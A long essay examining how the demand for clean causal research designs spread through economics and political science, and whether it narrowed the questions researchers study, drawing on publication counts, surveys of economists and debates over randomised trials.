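The mathematics already existed. Ehrlich had used instrumental variables in his death-penalty study, including past police spending and population size. He didn't explain why they were good instruments, and his critics hardly asked, because they were focused on which years to include and whether to use logarithms. According to Angrist and Pischke, the change was that economists began to expect researchers to defend their designs.

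In their history, the push came from labour economists who worked on training programmes. Ashenfelter had struggled since the 1970s to get stable estimates of the programmes' effects, and in 1987, a year after LaLonde's paper, he concluded that economists should use randomized trials. Younger economists found natural experiments in differences between US states. Gary Solon, for instance, studied unemployment benefits by comparing states that had tightened eligibility with states that hadn't. In 1995 a survey by Bruce Meyer introduced many economists to textbooks on research design that other social scientists had known for decades. By 2010 "What's your identification strategy?" was a routine question at seminars.

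As evidence of the change, Angrist and Pischke searched EconLit, an index of economics publications, for four phrases such as "identification strategy" and "control group". They found 19 uses in 1970–89 and 742 in 1990–2009. The counts aren't adjusted for growth in the literature, and they come from two economists who helped lead the movement they describe. As both admit, a paper that uses the phrase "research design" doesn't necessarily have a good one.

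*Causal Claims in Economics* (Garg and Fetzer, 2026) gives a better guide to the timing. Garg and Fetzer had a language model read the first 30 pages of 44,852 working papers from two large networks of economists, the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) in the United States and the Centre for Economic Policy Research in Europe. The model listed each claim that linked one thing to another and the method behind it. They ran the model nine times on each paper and kept the claims that appeared at least four times. They counted a claim as causal only if it rested on an experiment or a recognised design.

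In the average paper, 7.7% of claims met that test in 1990, 8.6% in 2000, 21.5% in 2010 and 31.7% in 2020. The share barely changed during the 1990s, when the designs were already gaining admirers, and most of the growth came more than a decade after LaLonde. The delay is consistent with the standard spreading as students trained in it became referees, though cheaper data could also explain it. Adjusting for the changing mix of fields reduces the estimated trend by only about 7%.

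About 11% of the papers Garg and Fetzer studied appeared in one of the five most prestigious economics journals. A paper whose claims were all causal was 2.7 percentage points more likely to appear there than a paper from the same year with no causal claims. Doubling the number of causal claims went with a gain of 1.4 points, while papers with more non-causal claims did slightly worse. The advantage is smaller than the seminar question suggests, and it may partly reflect who uses these designs, because the comparison doesn't adjust for field or author. Clean causal evidence looks close to compulsory for an applied paper in labour economics, but not for economics as a whole. Even in 2023, 28% of the working papers were theoretical or otherwise non-empirical, down from 51% in 1980.

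### How far the demand spread

Currie, Kleven and Zwiers (2020), in *Technology and Big Data Are Changing Economics*, tracked the vocabulary of the new methods in applied microeconomics, which includes labour, health and education. They saw growing demand for credibility and transparency, and more papers that assemble a "collage" of different kinds of evidence. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Tracking the Credibility Revolution across Fields*, extended the count to the rest of economics, using about 31,500 NBER working papers and 12,300 articles from eleven leading journals. In 2024, 63% of papers in applied microeconomics mentioned an experimental or quasi-experimental method, compared with 47% in finance and 39% in macroeconomics and other fields. Finance and macroeconomics were by then roughly where applied microeconomics had been in 2008–2010.

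Outside applied microeconomics, the growth was overwhelmingly in difference-in-differences. Including that method raises the share of finance papers that mention any of these methods by about 55%, compared with 30% in applied microeconomics. If those ratios hold for the 2024 figures, only about 30% of finance papers mention any other design. Particular techniques can also become less popular while the general standard remains. In an earlier version of the study, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2024) found that synthetic control, which builds a comparison group from a weighted mix of unaffected places, had been declining since 2020.

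The gaps between fields look wider in Garg and Fetzer's data, which record the support for each claim:

| Field | Causal share of claims before 2000 | Causal share of claims after 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 9.7% | 41.9% |
| Urban | 9.0% | 37.4% |
| Development | 6.9% | 37.2% |
| Finance | 6.6% | 22.1% |
| Macroeconomics | 6.3% | 12.9% |

The fields started close together and then diverged, partly because some questions fit the designs badly. A country has one central bank, and researchers cannot assign interest rates at random. In industrial organization, the study of competition between firms, Angrist and Pischke complained that a review had found only about 20 studies directly measuring how completed mergers affected prices, while labour economists had written hundreds on unions and wages. Merger researchers usually estimate how shoppers switch between products, assume a way in which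 firms compete, and simulate the merger. Angrist and Pischke thought this relied on too many assumptions, but they conceded that regulators have to judge a merger before it happens, when its effects cannot yet be measured.

### What the counts can and cannot show

A keyword count applies the same rule to thousands of papers, so it is good at showing when a vocabulary arrived and which fields adopted it first. If it overcounts by a similar amount every year, the trend is still informative. The level is less trustworthy, because a paper counts even if it mentions a natural experiment only to say that none was available, or to use an estimate from someone else's. That may be part of why 39% of papers in macroeconomics and other fields mention these methods when so few macroeconomic claims rest on them. Words also change meaning between fields. In finance, an "event study" has long meant a study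 of how share prices react to news, which may involve no comparison group.

Language models avoid some of these problems but introduce others. Garg and Fetzer's model classified 10.5% of papers from 1980 as using difference-in-differences, when few economists used the term. Some of those papers probably made the comparison without naming it, and the model probably misclassified others. If early papers did use the designs under other names, a keyword count would exaggerate the later growth.

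Using an approved design does not guarantee a correct result either. Lang (2025), in *How Credible Is the Credibility Revolution?*, modelled the test statistics published in leading economics journals and estimated that 41% of statistically significant findings were probably false positives, rising to 65% among those that only just reached significance. None of these counts shows whether a referee insisted on the design or what question the author would otherwise have asked.

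### Using the uneven spread as evidence

Because the standard spread unevenly, a researcher can combine the timing and dose tests in a difference-in-differences, with labour, health and development economics as the affected group and macroeconomics as the comparison group. If the standard narrowed economists' questions, the range of questions in the affected group should have shrunk relative to macroeconomics, mainly after 2000. Finance is about fifteen years behind, so any narrowing there should have come later.

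As with any difference-in-differences comparison, the groups might have diverged even without the standard. It spread first in fields full of local programmes and state laws, where researchers could most easily meet it, and those fields also gained more from new records on millions of individual people. The standard may also have affected the comparison group. A labour economist who can't find a clean design for a big question might take it to macroeconomics, where referees will accept a model. Labour economics would then look narrower and macroeconomics broader, and the gap between them would overstate the loss, because economists would still be studying the question.

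## Did economists turn to smaller questions as a result?

Many economists believe the demand for clean causal evidence led their colleagues to ask smaller questions. Counts of what economists publish give only patchy support for that belief, partly because they are bad at detecting small questions.

### What economists say

In October 2021, after three pioneers of natural experiments won the Nobel prize in economics, the Kent Clark Center asked its American and European panels whether researchers pursuing credible designs "often seek good answers instead of good questions". Eighty economists took part. After the Center weighted each answer by the respondent's stated confidence, 59% agreed, 30% were uncertain and 11% disagreed. Agreement was higher among the Americans (67%) than among the Europeans (53%).

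Aaron Edlin strongly agreed, because the profession still puts "a premium on clever identification strategies". Michael Greenstone strongly disagreed, calling the statement a straw man and asking whether the alternative was bad answers to good questions. Angus Deaton agreed, but was unsure what a good answer was "unless it is one derived by an approved method". Abhijit Banerjee gave no opinion, because he didn't know what the statement meant. Olivier Blanchard thought the complaint was outdated, since economists had begun with good answers and moved on to good questions.

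The percentages are weaker evidence than they appear. Five panellists objected to the word "often", and they voted in three different ways: Daron Acemoglu and Christopher Udry agreed, David Cutler and Barry Eichengreen were uncertain, and David Autor disagreed. The statement also included no comparison with the past. Larry Samuelson agreed with it but said the same was true of much of economics and the social sciences. In the same panels, 96% agreed that the new methods had improved economists' understanding of issues such as education and the minimum wage, so most of those who accept the complaint still think the change did good.

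Andre and Falk (2025), in *What's Worth Knowing?*, surveyed a far larger group. They used about 177,000 articles in 400 economics journals to identify 53,779 active researchers with a public email address, and in mid-2020 they invited all of them and 9,441 doctoral students. About 15% of the researchers responded, and the main results use the 7,794 who finished. Europeans were overrepresented and finance specialists underrepresented, so Andre and Falk weighted the responses to match the profession by gender, career length, output, citations, region and field. This weighting can't correct for the possibility that economists who are annoyed with the profession were more willing to take a twelve-minute survey about what it should change.

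About half of the respondents, chosen at random, were asked whether economics should put more weight on causal identification or on the importance of the question, compared with current practice. Of these, 56% chose importance, 26% chose identification, and 18% thought the balance was about right. In a later survey of 259 economists, Andre and Falk told respondents to consider only cases where the two conflict, and the preference for importance was even stronger. Among 174 editors and advisory board members at the top 50 journals, 54% also wanted more important questions, even if that meant weaker identification.

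Economists don't seem to know this about each other. In early 2022, Andre and Falk asked another 1,136 of them to guess how many colleagues had chosen importance. The average guess was 32%, and more than nine in ten guessed too low. Among those who do empirical work, 62% said that papers putting identification first were easier for them to publish well, while 17% said this of papers putting importance first. Since 80% also said that getting into a high-level journal was centrally important when they chose a topic, Andre and Falk suggest that economists may be stuck writing for referees who would privately prefer something else.

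A less flattering explanation is that an editor may sincerely want papers on more important questions but still reject a shaky one, because publishing a mistake would embarrass her and rejecting a good paper would not. Andre and Falk also mention this bias. If many editors behave this way, the low guesses describe colleagues' behavior fairly accurately, even though they understate what colleagues say they want.

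Neither survey can show that research topics changed, because nobody asked economists the same questions in 1980, when they might have been just as dissatisfied. It is also hard to oppose "importance", and respondents could each define it differently. When the other half of the sample divided the profession's output between subjects, economists who had published in only one subject typically gave it a share about ten percentage points larger than others did. The majority who wanted more important questions may therefore include many who want more research on their own subjects.

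### What economists publish

Changes in the relative size of fields count against the idea that the new standard drew economists towards fields where clean designs are easy to find. Angrist and colleagues sorted 134,892 papers from 80 journals into ten fields and found that the share in labour economics, where such designs are easy to find, has declined since the mid-to-late 1980s. The share in industrial organization, where they are scarce, has also declined, while microeconomics, which is mostly theory and needs no such design, grew to become the largest field. This pattern counts against the idea on the dose test. It also does so on the timing test, because labour's decline began when very few economists were meeting the new standard.

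But these shares depend on which journals exist. Part of the growth in microeconomics came from two theory journals founded in 1989 and 1991, which together published 218 papers in 2014. When Angrist and colleagues gave more weight to influential journals, labour's share still fell in the early years and then stayed flat. A group of smaller subjects, including environmental economics, urban economics and political economy, grew substantially, which looks more like broadening than narrowing. Journals are also a poor guide to what economists studied at the start. According to INET's *Is there really an empirical turn in economics?*, much early empirical work, on subjects such as farming, business cycles and the costs and benefits of public projects, appeared outside the major academic journals. If economists in government once answered big practical questions and later stopped, a count of journal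 articles would not show the change.

Andre and Falk tracked the subject codes that indexers assigned to economics articles from 2009 to 2019. Health, education and welfare gained about 0.14 percentage points a year, while industrial organization lost 0.12. This fits the dose test, since health economists rely on clean designs more than almost any other economists. But health, education and welfare was also among the three subjects that economists in the survey most wanted to expand, so if the standard did lead researchers there, they moved into work their colleagues consider neglected.

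Over the same decade, the total gap between what economists published and what they said they wanted grew by about seven percentage points. Finance contributed to this because its share, already almost ten points larger than respondents thought it should be, kept growing. The demand for causal designs is unlikely to be the cause, since finance was late to adopt them.

Citations from other disciplines are a rough measure of importance. Angrist, Azoulay and Ellison found that other disciplines cite economics more than they used to, and that much of the increase was in citations of empirical papers. If empirical economists had turned to trivial questions, researchers in other disciplines would probably have lost interest. However, a sociologist may cite an economics paper for its method without caring about its question.

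Garg and Fetzer provide the closest thing to direct evidence that the standard filters questions. They found that journals seem to reward papers connecting two rarely linked subjects mainly when the connection rests on a causal method. Those papers do not reliably attract more citations later. An economist with an unusual question may therefore need a clean research design more than one with a familiar question, which would discourage some unusual projects before they start.

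The subject counts would stay the same if economists replaced a study of how South Korea industrialised with a trial of small loans in forty villages, because both can be coded as development and growth.

### Counting trials in development economics

Development economics allows a more specific test. Randomised trials are easy to identify, and critics say the trials displaced research on a particular question, why some countries become rich.

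*The Influence of Randomized Controlled Trials on Development Economics Research* (2016) reports that the five most prestigious economics journals published no development trials in 2000 and ten in 2015. At the main development conference, trials rose from 8% of papers in 2005 to 63% in 2010, then stayed between 40% and 50% before falling to 28% at the last meeting covered. Banerjee, Duflo and Kremer, who wrote the paper, were leaders of the trial movement and shared a Nobel prize for it in 2019.

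So the timing fits a rapid shift in method, but it doesn't show that trials displaced other work. In Development Impact's *Have RCTs taken over development economics?*, the World Bank economist David McKenzie noted that the same five journals published 21 development papers of all kinds in 2000 and 32 in 2015. Excluding trials, the count rose from 21 to 22. Other work's share fell by a third even though the number of papers did not fall, but two single years are thin evidence. Across 14 journals, McKenzie found only 44 trials among 454 development papers in 2015. He also checked whether 53 younger members of a leading association of development economists worked only on trials. For the median member, trials made up 13% of publications.

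Leight, in *What does the development economics literature study the most?*, used AI coding tools to classify 1,600 development papers from 2021–2025 and compared the share of trials with McKenzie's figures:

| Journals | Trials, 2015 | Trials, 2021–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Five most prestigious | 31% | 29% |
| Three other general journals | 44% | 28% |
| *Journal of Development Economics* | 13% | 25% |

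The 13% may also cover two other development journals. Trials seem to have peaked at the general journals and spread to the specialist one, but they are not taking over the field. According to Marginal Revolution's *What is the profile of leading development economists* (2021), only 20% of new PhDs from top universities seeking jobs in development economics that year were presenting trials, and more than a quarter were using difference-in-differences. The pandemic had made fieldwork difficult that year.

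Leight also sorted the papers by topic. Firms were the most common, followed by labour, political economy, behavioural economics, and trade and macroeconomics. Health, education and agriculture, which people tend to associate with trials, were less common. Trade and macroeconomics made up 15% of development papers in the five most prestigious journals and 7% in the *Journal of Development Economics*. If the strictest journals had pushed out work on whole economies, their share should be the lower of the two. However, the comparison leaves out specialist journals in trade and macroeconomics, and Leight suspects that economists prefer to send such papers there rather than to a development journal.

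*Could development economics be more useful?*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, lists ten large theories of why countries grow rich, such as institutions, geography, culture and industrial policy, and gives a recent paper for each. Many of the papers' authors are not known as development economists, and most of the papers appeared outside development journals. These are examples rather than a count, but they suggest that economists still study why countries grow rich, often outside the field of development economics.

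If economists did turn to smaller questions, the change may have made development research less useful to policymakers. Hanney's *The development economics I'd like to see* describes a meeting on economic growth where almost nothing the policymakers and investors discussed appeared in development research. Piero Ghezzi, a former production minister of Peru, said he "wasn't too impressed" with the development literature. A minister looking for help with growth will naturally turn to development economists, and may not know that the relevant papers are in a macroeconomics journal.

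### The dispute over trials

Bédécarrats, Guérin and Roubaud (2020) edited a book by critics of randomised experiments, with an introduction by Deaton and chapters by Martin Ravallion and Lant Pritchett. Deaton had argued a decade earlier that evidence from such experiments has "no special priority" over other evidence. Ravallion (2020) uses arithmetic to make the case in *Should the Randomistas (Continue to) Rule?*

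Ravallion argues that nobody can rank randomised trials against non-randomised studies without knowing the case. In his example, a programme has no effect. A randomised trial gives the right answer on average, but it is expensive and so has few participants. A study without randomisation is biased and reports an average effect of −0.5, but it is cheap enough to include twice as many people, which halves the variance of its results from 2 to 1. The trial's result is within 0.5 of the truth 27% of the time, compared with 34% for the biased study. If the bias were large enough or the trial cheap enough, the trial would be more likely to come that close.

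A researcher who drops a question because she can't run a randomised trial loses little if only a trial can produce a believable answer. But if other methods sometimes do as well, she may be dropping questions she could have answered.

Ravallion thinks researchers often choose questions by whether they can randomise something. When they can't, he writes, they "turn to ask another question". Researchers can easily give textbooks or medicine to some households and not others, but placing a motorway at random is much harder, and a national reform has no untreated group. In a database of published evaluations, randomised trials made up 93% of evaluations in health but less than a third in transport, energy and urban development.

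He also gives an example of a question that changed. Landowners who cut down trees ignore the damage to the climate, and economists have long known that taxing them is a remedy. Researchers can't easily get a government to tax people at random, so in Uganda they instead tested payments that a local charity could hand out to owners who left their trees standing. The study is useful, but it tests a different policy. A payment makes forest owners richer and a tax makes them poorer, so the two could have different effects on how much forest people clear.

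The figures by sector are weaker evidence than the Ugandan case because they show which method evaluators used in each sector, but don't show how many evaluations transport would otherwise have had. The World Bank's own history is more convincing. Trials rose from 19% of its new impact evaluations before 2005 to more than 80% in 2007–10, and its internal evaluators found that the evaluations matched its development priorities poorly. But to show that the match got worse, we would also need to know how good it was before the switch to trials.

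Pritchett argued in 2019, as quoted in Noahpinion, that differences in anti-poverty programmes explain less than 1% of the variation in poverty, and that nearly all the rest is associated with growth in ordinary incomes. On that view, researchers who test programmes are studying something that happens in poor countries rather than why those countries are poor. The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde more recently made much the same complaint, saying that development economics should explain why South Korea got rich and Bolivia did not.

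Banerjee and colleagues reply that trials did not stay small. Researchers have randomised the pay of tax collectors in Pakistan, police reforms and pollution inspections in India, and changes to an Indian jobs programme that covered millions of workers. They also think trials raised the standard of other research without making its questions smaller. One study used land's suitability for ploughing to explain attitudes to women centuries later, and others traced the long-run effects of colonial institutions.

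As evidence of usefulness, Kremer and his coauthors examined projects backed by an American government aid fund. Many of those that went on to reach more than 100,000 people had started as small academic studies. This evidence calls for some caution because Kremer was the fund's scientific director, and the number of people a project reaches does not show how much it helped them. On the other side, Ravallion cites an interview in which Arvind Subramanian, India's former chief economic adviser, struggled to name a single trial that had helped with the policy questions he faced. A trial can matter a great deal, as when dozens of countries imitated the cash payments to poor mothers that Mexico had tested, but one case doesn't show that trials usually do.

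The defenders' better argument, I think most readers would agree, is the one about what economists could do instead.

Noahpinion argues that economists have tested the large theories of growth for decades without settling which are right, because they can't separate so many possible causes using a few dozen national histories. South Korea's rise, for example, happened only once, and the country differed from Bolivia in schooling, geography, bureaucracy, exports and its relations with the United States, among other things. Trials make up perhaps a fifth or a quarter of development papers, so moving everyone who runs them onto growth would add only modestly to the effort to test these theories. This argument is weaker if the most talented researchers are running the trials, which a count of papers doesn't measure.

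The two sides may also be describing different periods. Ogden (2020) argues that researchers who run trials rarely answered their critics directly but steadily changed their work in response to the criticism. That would fit Blanchard's remark that good questions came later.

### Whether small findings add up

The journalist Noam Scheiber wrote that young economists were neglecting poverty and unemployment to study television game shows, and Raj Chetty told him that people "think about the question less than the method". Angrist and Pischke replied in 2010 that Scheiber had confused a narrow setting with a trivial question.

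Economists have studied vendors at a sports stadium and bicycle messengers in Zurich. In the Zurich experiment, messengers earned a higher commission for one month and responded by working more. The experiment is useful beyond bicycle messengers because it measures how much more people work when their pay rises temporarily, which many economists need to know. Similarly, studies of gym memberships and mail-order winter clothing test whether people give too much weight to the present, which matters for policies on saving and job search.

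Narrow studies can together support a general claim that no single study could. Research on class size in several countries, with different ages and subjects, has produced similar estimates, with ten fewer pupils in a class raising test scores by about 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, a modest gain. Angrist studied the earnings of veterans from several wars and found that military service generally lowered later civilian pay, at least for white men.

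Accumulation works well when many people measure the same thing, but less well when a result depends on local details. In Kenya, a trial of a charity-run scheme found that pupils learned more from extra teachers on short-term contracts than from regular civil servants. When other researchers repeated it on a larger scale, with the government running one part and a charity the other, pupils gained only in the part run by the charity. The second trial corrected the first, but it needed funding and researchers willing to repeat earlier work. Ravallion points out that journals tend to publish the first paper on a subject prominently and later ones less so. Economics offers little reward for the later studies that accumulation depends on.

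Some large questions also can't be divided into small ones. A recent study described on Noahpinion measured how South Korea's industrial policy affected particular industries, which is about as close as a clean research design gets to explaining the country's rise. But subsidised industries may grow by taking workers and capital from others, so the effects on each industry may not add up to the effect on the country.

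Angrist and Pischke accept an incremental approach that gives the most weight to well-designed studies and treats other evidence as provisional. They also list large questions that economists have studied with good designs, such as how the slave trade affected African growth. These examples show that economists can study big questions under this standard, but they don't show how many others economists passed over because they couldn't find a similar design.

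### Research on the far future

In *The Short-Termism of 'Hard' Economics*, Noy and Noy (2022) argue that the very long-term future is one of the topics economists neglect. Following Akerlof, they blame an excessive preference for hard methods. They say economists recognise only three kinds of paper: theory, causal estimates from data, and models that combine the two. Forecasts, interviews, expert surveys and broad explanations don't fit these categories, though a question about the next century may need all of them.

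Climate change is their most developed case. In an influential model by William Nordhaus, a single formula gives the damage that warming does to the world economy:

D = 0.00236 × ΔT²

Here ΔT is the rise in temperature since preindustrial times, in degrees Celsius, and D is the share of output lost. Three degrees of warming reduces output by about 2%, and six degrees by about 8.5%. The formula does not account for uncertainty about the coefficient 0.00236 or for a small chance of catastrophe, which people worried about the far future care about most.

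The criticism of Nordhaus's model is fair, but the model is a poor example of harm from the demand for causal evidence. Nordhaus began this work in the 1970s, before that demand arose, and a referee who insisted on clean causal evidence would have objected to the model's formula. Noy and Noy have a better example in later studies that use past variation in weather as a natural experiment, a credible design that nevertheless can't measure the effects of a collapse that has never happened.

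Noy and Noy's other case is artificial intelligence. Economists had written a great deal about automation, jobs and inequality, mostly using historical data. A few prominent economists had also written about AI that improves itself and transforms economic growth. Noy and Noy found that, as of December 2022, all the papers they listed on that subject were working papers or book chapters. This looks like work moving to less demanding venues. But the papers dated from 2019 to 2021, and leading economics journals often take more than two years to accept a paper, so some may have been awaiting acceptance.

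If the standard turned economists away from the far future, they must also have studied it more before the standard arrived. Noy and Noy say that earlier economists used a wider range of methods, but the older work they cite on the far future is mainly theory, starting with Frank Ramsey's 1928 paper on how much each generation should save. Noy and Noy acknowledge that theorists still do such work well.

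## Did political science narrow when it adopted the same standard?

Political scientists adopted economists' demand for clean causal evidence after some delay, and they have since measured its spread in unusual detail. The discipline as a whole still covers about as many subjects as it did in 2003. Signs of narrowing appear in the most prestigious journals and within subjects such as colonial rule, where researchers once compared countries but now often compare districts within a country.

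### How far the standard spread

*The Credibility Revolution in Political Science* (Torreblanca, Dinneen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 91,632 articles from 156 political science journals published between 2003 and 2023. The sample leaves out the least cited journals but reaches much further down the ranking than most of the counts in economics. The main results concern the articles that used quantitative data to explain something, about a third of the total.

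Within that third, design-based studies rose from 15% to 40%. Model-based studies, whose causal claims depend mainly on the assumptions of a statistical model, fell from 57% to 39% (61% to 42% in an appendix breakdown). The language model agreed with human coders about a paper's design 73% of the time overall and 84% for design-based papers. Such errors make each figure approximate but are unlikely to have produced so large a rise in design-based studies.

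The appendix also gives the share of explanatory papers that used each of the main designs:

| Design | 2003 | 2013 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey experiment | 3.1% | 5.1% | 17.9% |
| Difference-in-differences | 0.5% | 2.5% | 6.4% |
| Matching and weighting | 2.1% | 4.6% | 5.1% |
| Instrumental variable | 2.3% | 4.9% | 3.4% |
| Field experiment | 3.6% | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| Regression discontinuity | 0.0% | 0.8% | 2.0% |
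| All design-based | 14.6% | 23.8% | 40.4% |

Survey experiments account for 57% of the growth in design-based work (14.8 of 25.8 percentage points). By 2023 they made up 44% of design-based papers. Field experiments, in which researchers change something in people's real surroundings, were no more common in 2023 than in 2003, although the 2003 figure comes from only 14 papers. Matching, which compares people affected by a policy with similar people who weren't, is the design least like an experiment, because it works only if the researcher has measured every difference that matters.

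If survey experiments are left out, design-based work rises only from 12% to 27%, and model-based studies still make up just over half of papers in 2023. Leaving them out also removes most of the difference between subfields. In 2023, 52% of explanatory papers on American politics were design-based, compared with 38% in comparative politics, which mostly covers politics in other countries. Without survey experiments, the figures are about 31% and 28%.

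### What a survey experiment can answer

A survey experiment randomly varies the information or wording that people see when they answer a survey. Suppose a political scientist wants to know whether corruption makes politicians lose elections. She could describe a mayor to 2,000 people, tell a random half of them that he took bribes, and ask everyone whether they would vote for him. Because the halves are random, she can attribute a difference in their answers to the information about the bribes. But the experiment measures what people say right after reading a sentence about a fictional mayor. In a real election, many voters would never hear about the bribes, some would read about them in a newspaper they distrust, and the other candidate might be corrupt too.

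Torreblanca and colleagues draw the same distinction. Researchers who run these experiments change the information people receive but leave policies and institutions as they are. They usually measure short-term shifts in attitude, which may be a poor guide to what people or governments later do. A political scientist who runs one could meet the new standard without finding a lottery or cutoff or persuading a government to cooperate. If reviewers ask for a clean design and don't much mind which one, the easiest will tend to spread fastest, along with the questions it can answer.

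The standard probably wasn't the only cause. Survey experiments come from psychology, where researchers used them to study how people form opinions, and a quick reaction may be what those researchers want to observe. Online panels also made the experiments cheap.

The most prestigious general journals depended relatively little on survey experiments. Over the whole period, excluding them lowers the design-based share in the *American Political Science Review* from 57% to 51%, compared with a drop from 52% to 28% in *Public Opinion Quarterly*. Outside the 20 most influential journals, survey experiments account for almost all the growth in design-based work. So most of the discipline has met the new standard mainly through survey experiments, while authors in the top journals have used a wider set of designs. These counts can't show how many of the people running survey experiments would otherwise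 have studied institutions.

### What the discipline writes about

In a companion study of the discipline's topics, three of the same researchers ran a statistical program on the first thousand words of 111,560 articles from the same two decades. The program groups words that tend to occur together into 30 topics, which the researchers named by hand. It describes each paper as a mixture of topics, such as 60% public opinion and 40% immigration.

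Few topics disappeared. Political communication, social movements, and race and immigration grew, while war, terrorism, lobbying and the US presidency shrank. Work on democracy and autocracy, which critics of the new standard might have expected to shrink, held steady. This is decent evidence that political scientists didn't abandon whole subjects. As in economics, though, topic counts miss changes within a subject. Specialists in democracy, for example, moved from studying regimes that mix elections with authoritarian rule to studying how democracies decay.

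The top 20 journals covered a narrower set of topics than the rest. They published relatively more on civil war, public opinion, public finance and quantitative methods, and less on European politics, post-Soviet politics and critical theory. These journals also adopted design-based work fastest, so the gap looks like redirection on the dose test. But if the standard had caused the gap, it should have widened as the standard spread. The researchers describe a growing split, though they also found that most topics rose or fell together in both groups of journals and that some gaps lasted throughout. Scholars based in the United States have long dominated the top journals, which may explain why those journals publish less on European politics. That explanation fits environmental politics less well. Research on it grew enormously over the two decades but remained hard to publish in the most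 prestigious journals.

Individual papers also focused more on one or two topics, especially after 2013. Researchers may simply have specialised more because the number of articles nearly tripled and nobody can read them all.

To measure originality, the researchers took each paper's two main topics and asked how often other papers had combined them in the previous three years, given how popular each topic was:

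novelty = 1 − (observed papers ÷ expected papers)

Political science became more novel, particularly in papers with several authors, by a measure that compares how often a pair of topics has appeared with how often chance would predict. If chance would have produced 100 papers on a pair and only 20 appeared, the next paper on that pair scores 0.8. If 150 appeared, it scores −0.5.

Novel papers earned more citations than other papers in the same journal and year, but the difference was tiny. Among papers by the same author, one that was one standard deviation more novel gained about 1% of a standard deviation in citations. The gain from concentrating on fewer topics was about five times as large. Novel papers were no more likely to appear in a top-20 journal, and they took five to ten years to overtake other papers in citations, by which time most tenure committees have decided.

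Top journals therefore gave political scientists little reason to try unusual combinations, but didn't measurably penalize those combinations either. In economics, Garg and Fetzer found that journals rewarded unusual connections mainly when a causal method supported them. The companion study didn't separate novel papers with a clean design from those without one, so it can't show whether political science journals do the same.

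### Where the other work went

The destination test gives a clearer answer here than it did in economics. Qualitative research increased, but more and more of it appeared in lower-ranked journals. Papers that use only qualitative methods, such as interviews and close study of a few cases, stayed at around 30% of the discipline's articles throughout. Annual output grew from about 3,500 articles to almost 10,000, which implies a rise from roughly 1,000 qualitative articles a year to 3,000. In the top 20 journals, the qualitative share fell by more than half, while the quantitative share rose from 70% to more than 85%.

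Model-based research followed a similar course. Its share of explanatory papers in Torreblanca and colleagues' sample fell by about a third, but the number of model-based papers grew from 233 in 2003 to 1,337 in 2023. It remained the usual approach outside the top journals.

Books don't seem to have provided another refuge, even though political scientists tend to use them for qualitative work and have more room in them for a long historical argument. In the companion study, political scientists who began publishing in 2014 and stayed in the discipline wrote 0.04 books a year over their first decade, compared with 0.07 for those who began in 2004. They also wrote fewer book chapters, but by their tenth year they were producing 46% more articles. Some projects that would once have become books may have become several articles, and others may never have been started.

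The standard does not fully explain this. Departments increasingly judge people by counts of articles and citations, which discourages books regardless of their methods. The shift to quantitative work also clearly began earlier, since 70% of papers in the top journals were already quantitative in 2003, when design-based work was still uncommon.

### Democratisation and state formation

Complaints that method was crowding out important questions also predate the demand for causal designs. A contributor to the APSA-CP Newsletter (2005), published by the American Political Science Association's comparative politics section, regretted that young scholars faced with a real political problem aimed only to test a falsifiable hypothesis loosely related to it. The complaint was about quantitative social science in general.

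Huber (2013) raised a similar worry about the new designs in *Is theory getting lost in the “identification revolution”?* Some supporters of these designs held that leading journals shouldn't publish research that fails to identify a cause. Huber replied that democracy, growth and inequality are impractical to randomise, and that because they affect one another, even a determined search for a natural experiment often fails. He accepted that on some questions another study without a clean design would waste everyone's time. But he thought there were fewer such questions than many people imagined, because on most questions researchers could still learn from a better theory or a pattern nobody had noticed.

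In *A Development Perspective on Causality*, Teele and Bateman give one reason historical change is especially awkward to study. Researchers can use a sudden event to separate before from after. But when an event unfolds over years and each step alters the next, as often happens with democratisation, its timing is part of what they have to explain, so they can't use it as a clean dividing line. Teele and Bateman think such events can still be studied with evidence but are harder to fit into the approved designs.

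Political scientists have nevertheless found designs for studying state-building and empire, though the questions can change as a result. In a symposium in the APSA-CP Newsletter (2026), Hillel Soifer compared two books on how Spanish colonial rule shaped development in Latin America. James Mahoney's 2010 book tries to explain why some countries became richer and healthier than others. Jenny Guardado's 2025 book starts instead from variation in the prices of colonial offices. The Spanish crown sold about 2,600 of these offices between 1670 and 1750 to raise money, and the price of the same post rose and fell with the crown's wars. Guardado found that provinces where offices sold for more later had more rebellions and have poorer social development today.

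Her evidence that the effects persisted is stronger than Mahoney's, in Soifer's view. But the crown never sold offices in the places it considered most strategic, so her main comparisons leave out the core of the empire. They therefore show only part of what colonial rule as a whole explains.

The same thing happens with national borders. Melissa Dell studied the lasting effects of a colonial system of forced labour in Peru by comparing districts on either side of its boundary. Sebastián Cortesi and Sebastián Mazzuca, also writing in the symposium, explain that adding nearby Bolivian districts would have undermined the design, because Bolivia has had different national policies since independence. A design that holds national differences constant can't explain them, and the older scholars mostly wanted to explain those differences.

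Cortesi and Mazzuca want their field to concentrate on the capacities of local governments. They argue that these capacities matter because many countries have handed schools and health care to provinces and towns, and that comparisons within a country allow more credible causal claims. The symposium's editors remark that the proposal "converts a methodological preference" into a research agenda. This is about as close as the record comes to showing researchers change direction as they choose what to study, but it is only a proposal by two scholars, who also have a good practical reason for it.

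*Comparative Politics and the New Area Studies* (2025) also describes a shift from datasets covering many countries to studies of particular countries and regions, and from large-scale to small-scale analysis. It draws on roughly 4,500 articles in leading journals and a survey of political scientists. The shift is partly a gain, because a researcher who spends years studying one country is less likely to misread it than one who relies on downloaded figures for 150 countries.

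Whether the smaller studies support general conclusions depends partly on theory. Huber imagines a flawless study in which Sweden happened to assign the number of seats in each local election district at random, and the number had no effect on how many parties formed. Leading theories predict no effect in a society as homogeneous as Sweden's, so researchers could learn almost nothing about divided societies from the result, though someone could easily conclude from it that district size never matters. Researchers learned to expect this difference between homogeneous and divided societies from older statistical comparisons of many countries, the kind of study that now has trouble meeting the standard.

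### Whether counting designs is the right measure

In *Measuring the Credibility Revolution in Political Science*, Pepinsky objects that a count of design-based papers underestimates how much the movement changed, because it also taught researchers to avoid causal claims they couldn't support. His example is his own reanalysis of Malaysia's 2013 election, in which he tested whether a district's ethnic make-up and its area, a rough guide to how urban it was, each helped to predict support for the ruling coalition. He made no causal claims, and says he wouldn't have written the paper that way without his training in the new methods, but a count of design-based papers would leave it out.

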